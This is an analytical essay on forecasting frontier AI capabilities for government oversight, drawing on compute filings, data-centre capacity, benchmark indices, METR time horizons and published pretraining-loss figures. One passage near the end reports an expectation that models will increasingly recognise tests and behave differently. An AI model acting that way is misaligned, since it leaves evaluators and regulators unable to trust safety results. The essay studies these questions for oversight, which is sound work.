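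Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that small experiments can mislead because many improvements help more as training runs get bigger. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times more efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times more efficient. This complicates the formula for effective compute, because growth in compute produces some of the growth in efficiency. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would probably grow more slowly, and the capability in the earlier example would arrive later than 2.6 years from now.

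Patel and Han's result also suggests that the standard compute filing doesn't capture improvements in the quality of training text. A developer that improved its text without using more of it would report the same parameters, tokens and operations as before, even though its model was better.

### Chips, buildings and power as early signs

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) argues that governments can use compute to gain a better view of AI capabilities and use. Compute is appealing for forecasting because someone has to order chips, construct a building and secure electricity before a developer can train a much larger model.

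How much notice a disclosure gives depends on the project. According to *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Podcast Digest's summary of an interview with Anthropic's chief financial officer, the company agreed in spring 2026 to take five gigawatts of Google's chips starting in 2027. The contract came most of a year before the first chips, and training and testing take months more. A large chip contract might therefore give one to two years' notice of the model it makes possible, and longer for capacity that arrives in later years.

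Forecasters can get similar notice from data centres. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, and follows the trend through 2028. A forecaster in late 2026 therefore has some basis for predicting the capacity of the largest sites two years ahead, but the grid ministry needs forecasts three years ahead.

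An analyst can use a power contract to estimate an upper limit on training compute. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws two kilowatts and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. One gigawatt would power 500,000 of these chips. If they ran at 40% of full speed for 90 days, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

A developer may use less compute for a training run than the ceiling allows, because it might use the site to serve customers or run thousands of small experiments. Plans also change even when the hardware is ready. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

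It can also be hard to tell who will use the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs from cloud companies. A chip order or a grid connection may therefore carry only the cloud company's name. Reports from owners of large clusters, like those the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, would show that the capacity existed but might not show which developer would train on it.

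World chip supply limits how long the leading developers can keep up their pace. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Frontier developers can increase their compute faster than that only by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% that year.

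If the three companies began with a quarter of the world's compute, increasing their share could at most quadruple their total. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry. They may reach that limit soon. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, discusses how those two developers could control most usable compute within a few years by outbidding everyone else. A forecaster who extends a trend of fivefold annual growth beyond that point needs a reason to expect chip production to speed up.

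### Frontier models trained with under 10²⁶ operations

In December 2026, Anthropic gave forecasters a rare chance to check their compute estimates. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress.

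The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, posted the same figure and said many of the models had used far less. The LessWrong user backslashN cites a clarification from McCandlish that the total includes reinforcement learning. The outlet also describes Kaplan's prediction that, as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it did not limit its own pace.

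The effect on forecasts depends on how the outside estimates were wrong. If they had been four times too high every year, correcting them would lower the whole trend but leave its slope the same. If they had become more exaggerated over time, forecasters would have overestimated how fast compute grew and underestimated how fast efficiency improved.

If effective compute did grow 24-fold in a year, as judged by what the models could do, but compute only doubled instead of quadrupling, then efficiency must have grown twelvefold instead of sixfold. The capability would still arrive in 1.4 years if both trends continued. But if something halted the growth of compute, such as a chip shortage or an international agreement, the halt would delay the capability less, and it would arrive in 1.9 years instead of 2.6. More of the forecast would also depend on the efficiency rate, which the filings don't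 include.

Anthropic's disclosure doesn't supply the missing data. It gives an upper limit for "most" of a year's models, which may differ greatly in size, so analysts can't plot a data point for any of them. With an actual figure and date for each model, analysts could have corrected their estimates and calculated the company's efficiency gains.

Kaplan's statement is a more serious problem for reporting thresholds. If a model advances the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, the cutoff in California and New York, rules like theirs may not require its developer to disclose anything about it. The missing models are also the most efficient ones, so an analyst who saw only models above the cutoff would underestimate how much capability developers can get from each operation and predict that capabilities will arrive later than they do.

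Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. That would bring more models into the filings for a while. But if efficiency grows sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 1.3 years. A legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring in smaller companies unless the rule also had a revenue or spending test. For forecasting, it would be better to require compute figures for all of a large developer's main models, whatever their size.

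One reply to the view that compute has lost its value as a signal is that the largest models may still be above the 10²⁶ line. Nesov points out that McCandlish's wording is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that the model whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will need about 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's guesses. He had previously put the initial training of some of Anthropic's smaller Opus models at 3 × 10²⁶ eight-bit operations and has now lowered that estimate. If he is right about the largest models, compute filings could still give notice of the first appearance of a new capability, even if they missed the models that soon matched it with less compute.

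The other reply is that developers need compute to discover better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it. On this view, a shortage of chips would slow efficiency gains as well as training.

The evidence on whether compute limits algorithmic progress is mixed. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. The requirement is also growing more slowly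 than the largest data centres. But the catalogue lists only successes, and a developer has to run many failed experiments to find each one. Compute probably limits algorithmic progress, though less tightly than it limits the size of a training run.

If frontier training gets cheap enough, developers that file nothing could also become important. backslashN worries that international agreements built on monitoring large computing clusters would miss dangerous projects on smaller ones. A forecast based on filings would have the same weakness, because it would cover only companies large enough to report.

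### How developers divide their compute

If algorithmic progress depends on experiments, the amount of compute used for them matters to a forecast. A developer with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing hardware, could perform roughly 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year at 40% of full speed. If its largest training run used 10²⁶ operations, a filing about that run would cover less than 1% of the year's compute and omit any experiments run with the rest.

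Changing how the company used the rest of its compute could matter more than making the training run slightly larger. If it moved half its chips from serving customers to research, its efficiency might start growing faster months before any new model appeared. Forecasters have long expected research to use much of a company's compute. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by 2027 a leading company would spend 35% of its compute on research experiments and 20% on generating synthetic training data.

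Anthropic published some figures of this kind in September 2026. The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research when explaining its choice of metrics, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

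The AI-driven share is more useful for forecasting than the safety share. If it rose to 40% over the following year, an analyst would have a reason to expect faster efficiency gains. The safety share is harder to interpret because, as Anthropic cautions in remarks reported by IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A small share of compute can therefore represent a large share of staff effort.

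Both figures describe a single week, which might have fallen in the middle of a big training run or just after one. Both are shares of research compute, so they would stay the same if Anthropic doubled its research compute and kept the same mix. An analyst would need both the shares and the total every month or quarter. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such metrics from inside the company, which could make a longer series more credible.

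Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a detailed way to keep these accounts. Their aim is to let companies prove that they have slowed down, but the same records would suit a forecaster. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the type and hours of chip used, who ran it, and which model or data it involved. It would convert different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories:

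- serving customers, with a separate entry for any of this work that the company later uses in training
- running safeguards that check for misuse
- research and development that makes AI more capable
- other research and development, including safety work
- idle chips, such as spares and new equipment not yet in use.

The company would publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion rates and an estimate of its error. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had counted as not improving capabilities, and an outside auditor would check the results.

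In Dean and Larsen's made-up example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. After it slows down, those shares become 19% and 51%. The share for capabilities research has fallen by about 70%, but the record of the company's largest training run might not change for months.

The scheme needs more work before a government could rely on it. Larsen and Dean (2026) published the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog and say there that they aren't very confident in any particular detail. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, and that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. An error of that size would be small beside a shift from 64% to 19%, but it could hide a gradual change from one quarter to the next.

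The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Work on making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could make it both safer and more capable. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors counting too much over counting too little, since a company trying to avoid a limit would exploit any gap. Forecasters can tolerate overcounting as long as it is consistent. If a company always overcounts by 10%, the growth rate is still correct. But if it changes the definition halfway through the series, forecasters could mistake the change for a real shift in research.

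## Forecasting from evaluation results

Test results measure a model's abilities directly, whereas an analyst working from compute figures has to guess how much ability a given number of operations produces. If a developer discloses that its model solved 62% of a set of software problems and 35% of a set of hacking exercises, the grid ministry can plot those scores by date without knowing anything about chips.

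Few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend. Scores can't show which model is better when every model fails a benchmark or every model passes it, and many benchmarks go from the first state to the second within a year or two. Developers then switch to harder tests, so disclosures from 2024 and 2026 might have no tests in common.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to connect such scores, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They give every model one number for ability and every benchmark one number for difficulty, and assume that a model's score depends on the gap between the two:

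score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose model A took only an easy benchmark, with a difficulty of 1, and scored 73%. Model B took only a hard one, with a difficulty of 2.5, and scored 27%. If α is 2 for both benchmarks, A's ability is 1.5 and B's is 2, so B is more capable despite its lower score. The formula also predicts that B would score 88% on the easy benchmark and A would score 12% on the hard one.

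The estimates of the two tests' difficulties come from other models that were scored on both. Ho and colleagues fitted all the numbers together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so only differences matter. The best models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, B is about eleven months ahead of A.

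A government could apply the same method to filings, but only if developers' tests overlap. If five developers each ran only their own private tests, no calculation could put their models on one scale. The regulator could ask all developers to run a few shared tests and let them choose the rest. This would cost developers much less than running a complete standard set.

A single index can't show how a model's abilities vary from task to task. In the paper's data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A developer that focused on hacking could likewise produce a model more dangerous to the grid than its index suggested. The ministry could reduce this problem by fitting the formula to security tests alone, if enough models had scores on them.

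A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that scores may show which of two models is better without showing how much better, in which case they can't measure the speed of progress. That is a good reason not to treat 0.55 units as a fixed amount of real-world ability. But a forecaster can still use the index if it predicts results that matter, and Ho and colleagues found that it was a fairly good predictor of the length of task a model can complete.

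### How uncertain the efficiency rate is

The sixfold efficiency growth in the earlier compute example matches the central estimate from this index. Ho and colleagues related ability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much ability increases with compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The value of k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes that a developer had built in the same way. Then b was calculated for the leading models to measure how fast it rose. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

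Only three model families, all Meta's Llama models, had enough public data to estimate k, with four models in each. The estimated annual gain is fourfold for the Llama 2 family and twentyfold for the Llama 3.1 family. Allowing for statistical error, the range is from no gain to fiftyfold. If compute grows fourfold a year, the hundredfold increase in effective compute from the earlier example could therefore take from ten months to 3.3 years.

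Filings could narrow that range considerably. A developer can train small versions of a design to predict how the large one will perform. If the developer reported the compute and test scores of those small models, analysts could estimate k for its current methods instead of using a figure from old Llama models.

### Measuring ability in human working time

A minister would struggle to interpret GPT-5's ability score of 2.65 in the paper. The research organisation METR uses a more familiar unit, time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

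METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time the model spends on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

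Forecasters extend the trend by counting doublings. Suppose an attack on the grid would take a skilled person 512 hours, about three months of full-time work, and the best model has a horizon of 16 hours. The model's successors need five doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the data go:

| Models included | Doubling time | Time for five doublings |
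|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.2 years |

None of these gives the ministry the three years it needs. Changing only the starting year moves the date by a year and a half.

Changing the test tasks also changes the estimated trend. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR could re-estimate the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. A government that wanted a consistent series would have to keep using old tests and ask developers to keep old models available for retesting.

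The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, including failed attempts and tasks that no person had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, that would shift the grid forecast by about five months.

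The formula also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models progressed through much of that easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth that METR measured in those years may be an artefact of the scale.

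### When the hardest tasks run out

By early 2026 the leading models could do most of METR's tasks. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs tasks a model fails in order to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Few such tasks remained for the leading models. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

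In May 2026 METR added a notice that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The grid ministry's forecast starts at 16 hours, about the highest horizon the suite could support in May, and depends entirely on horizons longer than that. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

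Longer tasks would help, but a task that takes a person three months is expensive to build and to time. A government could pay for some, and could also ask developers for their results on long internal projects, which have the advantage of being real work.

Results on real work may be very different from results on benchmarks. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's figures for its own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times longer. If horizons double every 131 days, that gap represents 1.8 years of progress. An attack on a working power grid would be messy, like other real work, so a benchmark trend could give a date that is too early.

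Time horizons also vary by subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth across these areas, but very different horizon lengths. A forecaster might reasonably use the growth rate from software tasks for industrial control systems, but would need tests on those systems to find the starting horizon.

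### Has progress accelerated?

A ministry that relies on a trend needs to know quickly when the trend changes. To study this, Ho and colleagues generated artificial test scores in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. They fitted a line with one bend to the data and flagged an acceleration if the slope after the bend was steep enough. With moderate noise, and if all developers' models began improving faster at the same time, this method detected the change within two to three months.

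The method also raised false alarms, reporting an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the artificial data contained none. Suppose an analyst checks 100 periods and progress doubled in speed in 20 of them. Even if the method caught all 20, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so most alarms would be wrong. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

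On real data, the same method showed that progress sped up 1.95-fold in spring 2024, just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. Epoch AI later reported that the ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four data series and checked how well each curve predicted the following months. The series were the ECI, time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

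Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. On those three, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. This may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for those conditions. But the data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change might not have shown up.

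The agreement among the other three measures is weaker evidence than it looks. The ECI and the mathematics index both use results from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so they would tend to move together anyway. All three also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well, so they would have agreed even if developers had improved only those skills.

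The ministry therefore has to ask which kind of task a grid attack resembles. A computer can easily check whether the power went off in a simulation, so a developer could train a model on that as it would on programming. Judging whether a message would persuade a real engineer to reveal a password is harder. The technical parts of an attack might follow the faster trend while the rest lag behind.

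### Forecasts that have come due

Pimpale and colleagues tested their six forecasting methods on 38 models, which they sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the exercise. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points:

| Starting from | Straight to the benchmark | Through ratings by human users | Through a summary of other benchmarks |
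|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The two best forecasting methods started from a model's release date, which requires no filing. A later release date reflects both more compute and better techniques, whereas the compute figure used in the tests covered only pretraining. This suggests that compute filings would improve a forecast only if they added information that the release date doesn't provide, such as notice of an unusually large training run. But the tests covered short periods, some of only two months, so they are weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

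In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used models' release dates and user ratings to predict benchmark scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, they predicted 54% for a simple agent (a model with a few basic tools) and 87% for the best setups anyone had built. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they predicted 55% and 66%.

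Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 82% on Cybench when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The upper forecast was about six points too high for software and 16 points too low for hacking, the subject that matters to the grid ministry. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because their method ignored the extra computation that newer models use while answering. They also had less evidence about well-designed hacking agents, since few people had tried to build them.

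They also predicted dates. Their central estimate for when a model would score 90% on SWE-bench Verified was around March 2026, and Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview that April. This was impressive for a forecast made more than a year ahead, although models may have seen some of the benchmark's public problems during training. Their 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, a range of nearly eight years from which the ministry would learn little.

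A forecast of time horizons went wrong much faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January prediction that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. The longest horizon was about five hours in January and about 12 by early March, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. Two months later, METR's notice about the 16-hour limit made the forecast hard to score, because the suite could no longer distinguish a model with a 24-hour horizon from one with a 40-hour horizon.

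A government that wants to learn from its forecasts should choose tests that will still be hard when it checks those forecasts. It should also record the agent setup that each forecast assumes. Otherwise officials won't know whether a forecast was wrong because of the model or the software around it.

### Why one task is harder to predict than average ability

Developers can predict pretraining loss from compute much more accurately than they can predict whether a model will pass a particular test. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find where predictability is lost.

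Schaeffer and colleagues first measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. The logarithm of that probability improved steadily as compute increased, and on one science benchmark, about 90% of questions showed a strong correlation between the two. But a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. When they compared the correct answer's probability with those of the other options, only about 40% of questions still showed a strong correlation with compute. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

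A model can have the same loss on a question whether or not it answers correctly, because the loss depends only on the probability it gives to the correct answer. Suppose that probability is 0.4 on a question with four options. The model answers correctly if it gives each wrong option 0.2, but fails if it gives one of them 0.6. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because shifts in probability among the wrong options don't cancel out.

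Success on long tasks is also hard to forecast, because a modest improvement at each step can cause a large jump in the overall success rate. For example, if an attack on a power grid has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes the attack 12% of the time. At 97% per step, it finishes 54% of the time. If developers reported how far each attempt got, analysts could detect the improvement before the success rate jumped.

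Other researchers have found that combined scores are easier to predict than individual ones. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work that found clearer trends after averaging dozens of benchmarks, and another study in which test performance was predictable only once a model's loss had fallen below a certain level. Pimpale and colleagues' later results also favor combined scores, since their most accurate method used a summary of many benchmarks as an intermediate step. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about a model's general ability while remaining unsure which tasks it will be able to do. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 don't resolve that uncertainty about tasks either.

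### Britain's pooled test results

Britain's AI Security Institute has come closest to pooling test results across developers for a government. In December 2025 it published trends from tests it had run on more than 30 models since late 2023. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to act without supervision, and how well safeguards resist misuse.

The cyber results are close to what the grid ministry needs. Models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the five doublings in the ministry's example would take 3.3 years, just long enough to replace the equipment. But the estimate only covers models up to late 2025, and METR found a shorter doubling time when it gave more weight to recent models.

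The institute left most models unnamed and published trends instead of the full set of scores, so outside forecasters can't combine the results with the ECI or check whether one developer produced most of the improvement. A ministry with access to the full data could do both.

### What filings would add to public scores

Forecasts would improve most if they included results from models that the public can't use. METR's main series covers public models, and METR cautions against treating it as a complete record of the most capable models. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, a ministry that received the scores at the start of internal use would have them four months before a public series could include them.

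Forecasters usually plot only models that set a new record, so public series also leave out costly training runs that brought no improvement. An analyst who sees only the successes will overestimate how much additional compute improves performance. Scores from earlier versions of the same model, saved during training, would also help by showing whether an ability rose gradually or appeared near the end of training.

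Analysts also need to know how hard a developer tried to draw out a model's abilities. In Pimpale and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent, while the best public agent using the model reached 62.2%. Two filings about the same model could therefore differ by about 29 points. A useful filing would list the tools, number of attempts and computation allowed for each task, along with results for individual questions. Ho and colleagues lacked those results for many benchmarks and would like to use them to build a better index.

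METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential company information, gives some idea of what inside access can add. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Officials might be able to see such evidence in a confidential filing, but they would need skilled researchers to interpret it. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible explanations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's remained uncertain how to combine the evidence.

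## The pretraining-loss figures published in late 2026

Pretraining loss is available earlier than test scores. It has also held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Developers almost never published it until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released four years of figures. Anthropic followed on 4 December. Forecasters could then check how much a government would learn from internal data of this kind.

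### Four years of loss at OpenAI

Pachocki gave the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. A loss is easier to interpret as a probability. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the actual next token.

| | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
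|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that produced notable mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

The differences look small because they are averages over every token. Many tokens in code are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or a name that has just appeared, so most of the improvement probably comes from a minority of tokens that are hard to predict.

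Pachocki treats predicting text and compressing it as the same task. A program can store a predictable token in fewer bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. He thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to compress an enormous body of data, and that the other techniques use that intelligence. He therefore expects progress on loss to bring "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the full passage, including Pachocki's admission that "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

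The grid ministry has the opposite problem, since it knows which capability it fears but not when it will arrive. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Analysts can match a capability to a level of loss only after it appears, as they have done for new mathematics at about 0.76.

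Pachocki also expects models at that level to recognise more often when they are being tested. If they then behave differently, the results of simulated grid attacks could become less reliable just when the ministry most needs them.

### Five months or almost three years

Two days after OpenAI's release, Cotra and Denain published METR's analysis, which fitted two connected straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The time to reach a target is the remaining distance divided by the annual fall:

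time = (current loss − target loss) / annual fall

| Annual fall in loss | From 0.76 to 0.70 | From 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 4.6 months | 6.2 months |
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |

Even at the slow rate, the ministry has slightly less than three years before loss reaches 0.70. At the fast rate, some of the five months had passed by the time OpenAI published the figures, because the model with a loss of 0.76 already existed.

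Both rates are uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. If the earlier rate was 0.022, 0.70 is between three and eight months away. The steep line covers only about nine months and a handful of models.

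The slow line averages two different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that it then barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A forecaster who left out GPT-3.5 would have found a rate close to zero and concluded that loss would take decades to reach 0.70.

The steep line can't continue for long, because a loss falling by 0.156 a year would reach zero in under five years. A model with zero loss would predict every token with certainty, but code contains choices that nobody could predict, such as what a programmer names a variable. Loss must therefore level off somewhere above zero. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged.

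The floor affects how much a given fall in loss means. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the error that a better model could still avoid if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. A forecaster who doesn't know the floor can't tell how large a step the next fall of 0.06 will be.

### What Anthropic's curve can confirm

Anthropic's reply gave forecasters a loss curve from a second company. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company plotted its loss from Claude 1 through its latest internal models, next to OpenAI's curve. Kaplan, who wrote the reply, cautioned that the heights of the two curves can't be compared, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units.

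The units differ because each company has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and shorter tokens are easier to predict. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 100 characters:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20 | 0.90 | 18.0 | 0.180 |
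| Company B | 30 | 0.65 | 19.5 | 0.195 |

Company B's model has the lower loss per token and seems to have passed Pachocki's level for new capabilities, but it predicted the text less well. In response to Davidmanheim's point, OpenAI employees said this mismatch is easy to adjust for, and measuring loss per character instead of per token does so.

The choice of text is harder to correct for. Routine code is more predictable than a new novel, so two equally good models will have different losses if one company tests on code and the other on fiction. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a dataset for all the companies to test on. But a company that had trained on more text like that dataset would still have an advantage. For that reason, Patel and Han used benchmark scores instead of loss to compare models they had trained on different data.

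Forecasters can still compare the curves' shapes. If company B keeps the same tokenizer and test text, its loss per token is always the same multiple of its loss per character. A sevenfold acceleration therefore has the same size and start date in either unit. So a government can compare when each company's curve bends and by what factor, though not how far each company has got.

METR made this comparison in an update to its November analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggested that this was partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

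### Acceleration, catch-up or artefact

The most worrying explanation for OpenAI's steep fall is that AI research has become permanently faster, partly because AI systems now do more of it. The new rate might then continue or increase. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

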